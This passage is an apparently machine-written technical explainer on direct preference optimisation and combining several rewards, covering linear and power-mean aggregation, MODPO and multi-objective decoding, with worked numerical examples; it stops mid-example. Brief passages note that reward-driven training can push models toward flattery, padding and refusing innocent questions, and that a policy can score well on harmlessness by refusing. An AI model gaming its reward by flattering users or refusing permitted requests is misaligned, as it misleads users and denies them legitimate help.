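# Direct preference optimisation and non-linear reward aggregation

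## Preference training with one objective and with several

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as an alternative that requires less computation than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a model that scores responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. In the basic version, each response has a single score. But a developer may want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and different groups of people may want different answers. Each response then has several scores, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. The usual choice is to add them up with fixed weights. A non-linear option is to judge a response by its lowest score.

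### From comparisons to a policy

Given a prompt x, a language model generates a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and a complete response counts as one action.

Pretraining on web text yields a policy that continues text plausibly, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers trains it to answer questions. Neither step trains it to give the answer people would most like. Nobody can write a formula for that answer, but people can often recognise it. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that it is easy to tell which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. So an annotator, formerly a person and now often another AI model, sees two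 responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

To turn these picks into numbers, developers assume that every response has a hidden *reward* r(x,y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often one response beats the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates r, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

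This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a developer cannot determine this *prompt-dependent offset* from comparisons, however many they collect. This is harmless with a single reward, because the offset also leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

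Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. The whole second term is the *KL penalty*.

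The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is accurate mainly on responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards responses that score well but serve users badly. Lambert mentions padding, flattery, and refusals of innocent questions such as how to kill a Linux process. The penalty also helps keep responses varied, whereas maximising reward alone would concentrate the policy on a few high-scoring responses.

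This two-stage route is expensive and often unstable. DPO replaces it with a single loss on the comparisons, using the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, though reinforcement learning generally performs better when only the end result matters. DPO dominated the training of open models in 2024. Its main attraction is that it is *reward-free*, meaning it needs neither a separately trained reward model nor a judge to assign scores.

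### Several objectives, several groups

The standard example of two objectives comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored near chance if the two objectives were unrelated, so the result suggests that in these data, responses that score high for helpfulness often score low for harmlessness.

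One could still train a single reward model on both sets together. Bai and colleagues did so and found that it learned both objectives, and that larger models did so more reliably. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report less encouraging results from the same data in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. Of the test cases that at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed model also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because two models with opposite preferences will between them get nearly every pair right, however good or bad each one is. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, whereas the largest of Bai's had 52 billion parameters. The interference is therefore probably real, but its size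 in a large modern model is still an open question.

A simpler reason to keep objectives separate is that annotators find the separate questions easier. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall judgement. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) similarly argue that it is easier to judge which of two essays is clearer, or more novel, than which is better.

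Separate rewards can also represent the preferences of different groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set up a majority that liked film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority that liked short ones. A policy trained on a single reward for both groups produced very positive reviews and ignored length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pooled labels as an implicit aggregation rule. When labels are pooled, the fitting procedure determines how preferences are combined. A developer can make that choice explicitly by recording which group each comparison came from and giving each group its own reward.

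Groups and objectives then look alike mathematically, so r₁, …, r_m can stand for either. The two can also occur together. In Xiong and Singh's multi-group setting, all groups share one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but they differ in how they want the two combined.

### Rules for combining rewards

An *aggregation rule* is a function g that turns several rewards into one number. *Linear scalarisation* adds the rewards with fixed weights, α₁r₁ + … + α_m r_m, where the weights are non-negative and here sum to 1. According to Xiong and Singh, nearly all earlier work on language models with several objectives used this rule. Its drawback is that a large gain on one objective can offset a large loss on another. With equal weights, a response that gains three points of helpfulness and loses three points of harmlessness has the same total as before, however low its harmlessness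 already was.

A small example, the *three-response example*, shows what this does. There is one prompt with three possible responses, and each has a reward for helpfulness and a reward for harmlessness:

- A has rewards (4, 1). Think of a full answer to a risky question.
- B has rewards (1, 4), like a flat refusal.
- C has rewards (2, 2), like a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

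The reference policy gives each of the three responses probability 1/3, and β is 1. With equal weights on the objectives, A and B each score 2.5 and C scores 2, so C ranks last. Taking the minimum across the objectives instead gives A and B a score of 1 each and leaves C at 2, so C ranks first.

A developer might understandably prefer C, but no linear rule can express that preference, whatever the weights. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, then A scores 1 + 3w, B scores 4 − 3w, and C always scores 2. C beats A only if w is below 1/3 and beats B only if w is above 2/3, so no weight gives C the highest score.

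Researchers studying fairness in reinforcement learning criticise linear aggregation in general terms. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, say an aggregation rule should score an outcome higher when someone gains and nobody loses (efficiency), give the same score regardless of who receives which reward (impartiality), and favour a more even distribution over a less even one (equity). An unweighted sum is efficient and impartial but generally not equitable, because it depends only on the total. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, also hold that linear scalarisation cannot capture max-min fairness or the Nash criterion.

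The *power mean* joins these rules into one family:

M_p = (α₁r₁^p + … + α_m r_m^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, and with equal weights, maximising that mean is the same as maximising the *Nash product* r₁ × … × r_m. As p falls towards minus infinity it tends to the minimum, and maximising the minimum is the *max-min objective*. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the welfare economics terms utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare for these three cases with equal weights. Apart from the minimum, the non-linear members of the family generally need positive rewards, and comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

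With equal weights, the three responses score as follows.

| p | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 2 |

C scores 2 at every value of p because both its rewards are 2. The scores of A and B fall as p decreases, because their lower reward counts for more. The ranking reverses at p = 0, where all three responses tie with a Nash product of 4. A non-linear rule can therefore still rank A and B above C, as it does at p = 0.5.

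The minimum is not necessarily the right rule. It treats rewards of (2, 2) and (2, 100) as equally good, but most people would think it wasteful to settle for the first when the second is available. How much priority to give the worst-off is a moral or practical choice, and the exponent p is a convenient way to specify it.

### One response at a time, or on average

A policy produces many responses, so a developer also has to decide when to apply the rule. *Per-response aggregation* applies it to the rewards of each response and then averages over responses:

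E[g(r₁(x,y), …, r_m(x,y))].

*Aggregation of averages* takes the average of each reward first and applies the rule once, at the end:

g(E[r₁(x,y)], …, E[r_m(x,y)]).

For a weighted sum, per-response aggregation and aggregation of averages give the same number, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For other rules, the two methods can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, if the rule is the minimum and we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that always gives C scores 2 under both methods. A policy that gives A half the time and B the other half scores 1 under per-response aggregation, because each of its responses has a minimum of 1. But its average rewards are (2.5, 2.5), so it scores 2.5 under aggregation of averages, which ranks it above C.

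Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have distinguished these two criteria for years. They call the per-response kind *expected scalarised returns* and the kind that works on averages *scalarised expected returns*. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls scalarised expected returns the more common criterion in that field. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the one above, using the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. An even mix of two lopsided actions scores log 25 if the rewards are averaged first, but only log 9 if each outcome is scored separately and the scores are then averaged. A compromise action scores log 16 either way.

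Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that the appropriate criterion depends on whether anyone has to live with a single outcome. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares how it turns out. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can care about average speed and power use. Siddique and colleagues make the stronger claim that only the welfare of the averages properly guarantees fair treatment across objectives.

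That seems too firm for language models. Suppose the second reward measures harmlessness. A user who receives A gets a harmful answer, and refusing the next user does not undo it, so the per-response criterion looks right. If the two rewards instead belong to two groups of regular users, alternating between A and B can be a reasonable way to take turns, and averages look right. Averages usually run over prompts as well. Zhong and colleagues define a policy's value to a group that way, so good answers on one topic can make up for bad ones on another.

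Papers use "non-linear aggregation" for both criteria, sometimes within a few pages. Xiong and Singh introduce the power mean as a way to combine the rewards of each response, but then define their algorithm's goal in terms of average rewards. The max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues also concerns averages, since the aim is to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest.

DPO does not need a reward model because, for a single reward, the best policy and the reward determine each other closely enough that comparisons can train the policy directly. When a non-linear rule combines several rewards, can a developer still train the policy from comparisons alone, and does it matter whether the rule applies to each response's rewards or to the average rewards? If comparisons alone are not enough, what extra information does a working method need, and does using it amount to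 bringing back the reward model?

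## How DPO replaces the reward model with the policy

In RLHF, a developer fits a reward to the comparisons and then searches for the policy that does best on it. A formula gives the result of that search in advance. Rafailov and colleagues invert this formula to find, for any policy, the reward that would make that policy the best one. They then fit this reward to the comparisons. The policy is the only adjustable part of the reward, so fitting the reward trains the policy.

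### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where both sums run over every possible response. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. If a policy can take any distribution for each prompt, the one that maximises J prompt by prompt also maximises the average over prompts. That policy is

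π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the *partition function* Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

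J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy π now appears only in the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is largest when π = π*.

In the three-response example, suppose only the first objective, helpfulness, counts. The rewards of A, B and C are then 4, 1 and 2. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to e⁴, e¹ and e², or about 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives about (0.844, 0.042, 0.114). The value of J for this policy is 3.07. Always giving A has a higher expected reward but a larger KL penalty, and its J is 2.90. The reference policy's J is 2.33.

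### From the formula to a loss

DPO uses the equation solved for r. For any policy π, the *implicit reward* is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is positive when π makes the response more likely than π_ref does, and negative when π makes it less likely. A developer can compute it by running both models on the response.

The other term, β log Z(x), is the obstacle. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses that are exactly 100 tokens long. Even estimating the sum is expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Both rewards therefore contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

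P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))
= σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

If an annotator compared answers to two different prompts, the two partition functions would differ, so they would not cancel. The partition function also does not cancel when responses are scored singly. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that the algorithm then has to learn the missing term. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) does cancel for rankings of several responses to one prompt under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings.

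The last step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, and chooses θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The average is over the comparisons. The loss is the usual one for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's score.

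In the example, minimising the loss recovers the right policy. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only helpfulness pick A over B 95% of the time, A over C 88% of the time, and C over B 73% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, which requires implicit reward gaps of 3, 2 and 1. A must then be e³ times as likely as B and e² times as likely as C. The only probabilities that meet both conditions and sum to 1 are again (0.844, 0.042, 0.114).

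The implicit rewards of A, B and C under this policy are 0.93, −2.07 and −1.07. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z(x), or 3.07, so A and B still differ by exactly 3. DPO thus recovers the rewards up to a prompt-dependent offset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an implicit reward that differs from it only by such an offset. Among all the rewards that differ only in this way, the implicit reward is the one whose partition function equals 1. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 therefore fixes its zero point, which contains no information from the annotators.

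In real datasets, unlike in the example, A may beat B in every recorded comparison. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Training can therefore move the policy much further from π_ref than the chosen β would imply.

Each training step pushes the policy towards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The loss depends only on that gap, so the chosen response can become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. Each pair's gradient is weighted by β times σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of β/2. Once the implicit reward of the chosen response is 3 higher than that of the rejected one, the weight falls to about 0.05β, so training concentrates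 on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate.

The DPO paper also reports a test of how well DPO optimises the objective in practice. GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO got more reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from how well each one reaches it. But the test used a small model and a simple reward, and Lambert's view that reinforcement learning usually gives better final results is based on much broader experience.

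### What the derivation relies on

Each step uses a different property of the problem:

- The formula for π* needs an objective whose reward part is linear in the policy's probabilities. Each response contributes π(y|x) r(x,y), and r(x,y) stays the same however likely the other responses are.
- Recovering r from π* needs a penalty that can be inverted. The KL penalty qualifies because π* gives a positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce.
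- The cancellation of Z(x) needs comparisons that depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt.
- The fit needs one reward behind all the comparisons. If the annotators have different tastes, the loss still fits a single reward to all of them.

The reward r can combine several objectives, as long as it gives each response one fixed number and the comparisons reflect that number. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent π*, which may not be true of real language models.

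### Other penalties, choice models and losses

The logarithm in the implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace that penalty with β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where f is a convex function. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty back. Suppose the best policy gives every response a positive probability. Moving a little probability from one response to another then cannot improve the objective, so r(x,y) − β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must have the same value λ(x) for every response. Hence

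r(x,y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x).

The term λ(x) replaces β log Z(x), up to a constant, and cancels in the same way. If the KL divergence is taken in the other direction, as KL(π_ref‖π), then f′(u) = −1/u and the implicit reward becomes −β π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x).

This works only if f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0, which ensures that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that π_ref allows. The chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u − 1)², does not meet these conditions. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives its best policy as π_ref(y|x) × [1 + (r(x,y) − τ(x))/(2β)], with negative values replaced by zero and τ(x) chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, this policy gives A 83% of the time, C 17% of the time, and B never. The policy would be the same if B's reward were any value up to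 1.5, so B's reward can't be recovered from it.

The choice of penalty also affects results. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Wang and colleagues measured an alignment accuracy of 67.2% with the usual KL penalty. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty lowered accuracy to 54.3% but produced more varied responses.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also generalises the choice model and the loss. The probability of choosing y over y′ becomes F(u(x,y) − u(x,y′)), where u gives each response a number and F is any strictly increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. When that sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that the annotator declines to choose, an option that Bradley-Terry lacks. The penalty can be any Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL, and the normalising term still cancels.

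Their main theorem is that any strictly increasing loss function is compatible with any choice model of this kind. The loss need not be convex, although nearly all variants of DPO use a convex one. A developer can therefore change the loss without needing a new theory of human choice to justify it. The theorem does not show which loss works best. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared three settings of a new loss with an exponential loss, and the new loss won between 44.6% and 54.5% of the time.

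They also explain why the logarithm is hard to avoid. They require the penalty to come from a *proper* loss, one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If there are more than two responses and each response's term in that loss depends only on its own probability, that term must be a logarithm.

Even in this general form, the model of choice gives each response a single number, and only differences between those numbers matter.

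### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO can reach the optimum of its objective and still leave the better response less likely than the worse one. For any pair of responses, the formula for π* implies

log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

Suppose the reference policy makes B 100 times as likely as A. With β = 1, a reward gap of 3 in A's favour multiplies the odds of A over B by about 20, so the best policy still produces B about five times as often as A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only when the RLHF optimum makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

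That conclusion is too strong. The derivation uses the difference in implicit rewards, which is still 3 here, and does not require A to be more likely than B. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the RLHF optimum also favours B in this situation, so the problem lies in the objective that both methods share. But they are right to warn that a falling DPO loss shows that the policy favours the chosen responses more than π_ref did, and that the rejected responses may still be more likely.

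The limited flexibility of real models is a more serious problem for the derivation. The proof that π* is optimal allows the policy to be any distribution, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses the case where no setting of the parameters produces the true reward, even up to an offset. DPO then picks, from the implicit rewards the model can express, the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. These weights can determine which response the policy favours, whereas they would not affect the result in the limit of unlimited data if the model could express the true reward and the comparisons linked all the responses to a prompt.

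Gopalan and colleagues show this with three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes a₁ more likely and a₂ less likely, and no value of θ reproduces all three reward gaps. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. With β = 1, DPO matches their reward gap by setting θ close to 1, and the probabilities become about 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response, a₂, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. If almost all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₂ instead, θ ends up near −0.5, a₂ is the most likely response, and the average reward rises to about 2.2.

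The failure occurs even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward here, because leaving the policy unchanged would score higher. A separate reward model also has an easier task than a DPO policy. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the reward model only has to approximate the reward, whereas the DPO policy has to capture a token-by-token quantity that mixes the reward with the reference policy's behaviour. This helps explain why developers can often use a small reward model but cannot make the policy too small.

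Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty discourages them from absorbing the rest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the extra numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing labelling mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from rewards that the policy cannot express.

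## Why a weighted sum of rewards keeps the derivation intact

If annotators compared responses by a weighted sum of rewards, a developer could run ordinary DPO on their choices, since the sum gives each response one fixed number. Usually, though, annotators judge which response is more helpful in one set of comparisons and which is less harmful in another, and never compare responses by the sum. The developer can still optimise for the sum, because adding rewards corresponds to multiplying policies.

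### Multiplying the single-objective policies

Let π_i be the best policy for reward r_i alone, with the same reference policy and the same β for every objective. It equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x). Raising each of these policies to its weight w_i and multiplying them gives

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y)/β) / Π_i Z_i(x)^(w_i).

The weights sum to 1, so π_ref appears exactly once. The denominator depends only on the prompt. Everything else on the right is the formula for the best policy under the reward Σ_i w_i r_i, before normalisation. That policy is therefore

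π_w(y|x) = Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) / Σ_y′ Π_i π_i(y′|x)^(w_i).

In the three-response example, the best policy for helpfulness gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.844, 0.042, 0.114), and the best policy for harmlessness gives (0.042, 0.844, 0.114). To combine them with equal weights, we take the square root of the product of each response's two probabilities, which is 0.188 for A, 0.188 for B and 0.114 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.491, gives about (0.384, 0.384, 0.233). Solving directly with the weighted rewards of 2.5, 2.5 and 2 gives the same probabilities, because e^2.5, e^2.5 and e^2 are in the same proportions.

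Multiplying the two policies is different from choosing between them at random. Each policy produces C 11% of the time, so a coin flip between them would too. The product gives C twice that probability, because A and B each have a very low probability under one of the policies, which makes their products small.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) describes the product as a consensus. As the previous section showed, J(π) for one objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π_i). Taking the weighted average over objectives shows that the best policy for the weighted reward minimises the weighted average of KL(π‖π_i). The product minimises that average for any set of policies, however they were trained, but it is the best policy for the weighted reward only if each π_i is optimal for its own reward.

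The weights need not sum to 1. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the general formula, which has an extra factor of π_ref raised to the power 1 − Σ_i w_i. Setting both weights in the example to 1 multiplies the two policies and divides by π_ref, which gives about (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). Halving β with both weights at 1/2 would give the same result. The sum of the weights therefore sets how far the policy moves from the reference, and their ratios set the trade-off between the rewards.

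### Why the unknown offsets do no harm

Comparisons reveal each reward only up to a prompt-dependent offset c_i(x). Adding these offsets changes the weighted reward to

Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y) + Σ_i w_i c_i(x).

The second sum is constant for a given prompt, so, like the offset of a single reward, it does not change the probabilities. If every harmlessness reward in the example were 10 points higher, the weighted rewards would be 7.5, 7.5 and 7, and the probabilities would stay at (0.384, 0.384, 0.233). A developer can therefore combine two rewards without knowing where zero lies on either scale, whereas most non-linear rules require that knowledge.

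The scale of each reward does matter, however. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an objective on which annotators choose more consistently has larger reward gaps, so it has more influence at the same nominal weight. Equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness therefore do not guarantee that the two have equal influence.

### Multi-objective DPO

The product formula requires a trained policy for every objective. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead train a single policy for a chosen set of weights. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), uses the comparisons for one objective, k, and known rewards for the others.

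The derivation starts by writing the weighted reward through its best policy:

Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y) = β log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Solving for r_k gives

r_k(x,y) = (1/w_k) [β log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i r_i(x,y)].

The comparisons for objective k follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r_k, so only the difference between two such expressions matters, and Z(x) cancels as before. Let h_θ be the implicit reward of the policy in training, and let Δ stand for the value at the chosen response minus the value at the rejected one. The loss is then

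L(θ) = −E[log σ((Δh_θ − Σ_{i≠k} w_i Δr_i) / w_k)].

This is the DPO loss with two changes. The sum over the other objectives is a *margin*, which shifts the gap the policy has to reach, and the whole expression is divided by w_k.

The example shows how the margin works when the data are helpfulness comparisons and the weights are equal. Annotators prefer A to B by 3 points on helpfulness, but A is 3 points worse on harmlessness. The expression inside the sigmoid must equal 3 to match the annotators, so (Δh_θ + 1.5)/0.5 = 3 and Δh_θ = 0. The policy learns to make A and B equally likely, although it trains only on comparisons that strongly favour A. For A against C, the helpfulness gap is 2 and the harmlessness gap is −1, which gives Δh_θ = 0.5. A should then be e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as C, which matches the product.

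The method requires a developer to have a reward for every objective except k and to train a new policy for every set of weights. It can also amplify errors in those rewards, because it divides by w_k. If w_k is 0.1 and the other objective has weight 0.9, an error in the other objective's reward gap is multiplied by nine.

Whether MODPO is reward-free depends on where the margin comes from. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first trained a policy with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons and used its implicit reward as the margin. That version uses only comparisons and policy probabilities, though it requires an additional model. In their question-answering experiments, they used existing reward models. They also describe an extreme case in which no objective has comparisons. The developer labels pairs at random, which corresponds to a reward that is the same for every response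 to a prompt, so the policy is trained only by the margin, which comes from reward models.

The safety experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. In one version, the ground-truth labels came from two existing reward models. MODPO's trade-offs between the two objectives were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF, which fits all the reward models and then runs reinforcement learning on their weighted sum. MODPO did better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can score well on harmlessness by refusing. MODPO also beat a baseline that sums the two datasets' DPO losses instead of their rewards. In the version with real human labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges, and they also favoured MODPO over RLHF.

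For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote long answers based on Wikipedia passages. One objective was overall human preference, and the other was relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO outperformed multi-objective RLHF at similar KL divergence, most clearly for relevance and accuracy. When accuracy had a high weight, some models learned to copy passages word for word. The scores came from the same kind of reward models that guided the training, so they do not show whether people would have preferred the answers.

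Training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF in the safety task, and 9.4 and 34.0 hours respectively in question answering. These figures exclude the time needed to train the margin rewards, which a developer can reuse for every set of weights. Training was roughly 3.5 times faster with MODPO, as one would expect from replacing reinforcement learning with a DPO-style loss. The evidence on quality is more limited, since the tests used small models from 2023, automatic judges, and at most three objectives.

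### Multi-objective decoding

With two objectives, covering the range of trade-offs in steps of 0.1 takes eleven MODPO runs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more objectives. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid these runs by applying the product formula while the model writes. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), needs one trained policy per objective. At each step, every policy assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the decoder picks the token s with the largest value of

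Π_i π_i(s|x, y_<t)^(w_i),

where y_<t is the text so far. A user can change the weights between one response and the next without any training. If DPO produced the policies, the whole procedure is reward-free. The price is that all the policies have to run at every token, and they must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

Shi and colleagues extend the formula to other penalties. For the convex functions f of the previous section, each reward equals β f′(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for the prompt. Taking the weighted sum and inverting f′ gives

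π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)^(−1)(Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − c(x)).

With the KL penalty, c(x) only rescales all the probabilities, so a search for the most likely response can ignore it. With other penalties, c(x) is inside a non-linear function, so leaving it out can change which response ranks first. MOD still leaves it out, which Shi and colleagues justify by changing the decoder's goal to finding the response that π_ref makes most likely among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold.

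Without a KL penalty, the best policies for the individual rewards may not be enough to find the best policy for their weighted sum. Suppose there are four responses, with rewards (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). The best policy for the first reward always gives the first response, and the best policy for the second reward always gives the second. With equal weights, the third response is best, but neither policy ever produces the third or the fourth, so we can't tell from the policies which of those two is better. The KL penalty removes this problem because neither policy then rules out any response.

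In tests with Llama 2 7B, MOD generally produced better trade-offs than *rewarded soups*, a method that averages the policies' parameters. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. It did worse than multi-objective RLHF at balancing harmlessness with humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on BeaverTails.

Another test combined two 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained only on examples, although their rewards and reference policies do not match what the theory assumes. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45% of coding problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights it solved 22%, fewer than any of the three models by itself.

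### Whole responses and single tokens

The product formula applies to whole responses, whereas MOD combines predictions one token at a time. The two generally give different distributions, as Kurennoy and colleagues show with a small example. Two equally weighted policies each write two tokens. Both choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both give the two possible continuations equal probability. After 1, one policy gives the first continuation a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

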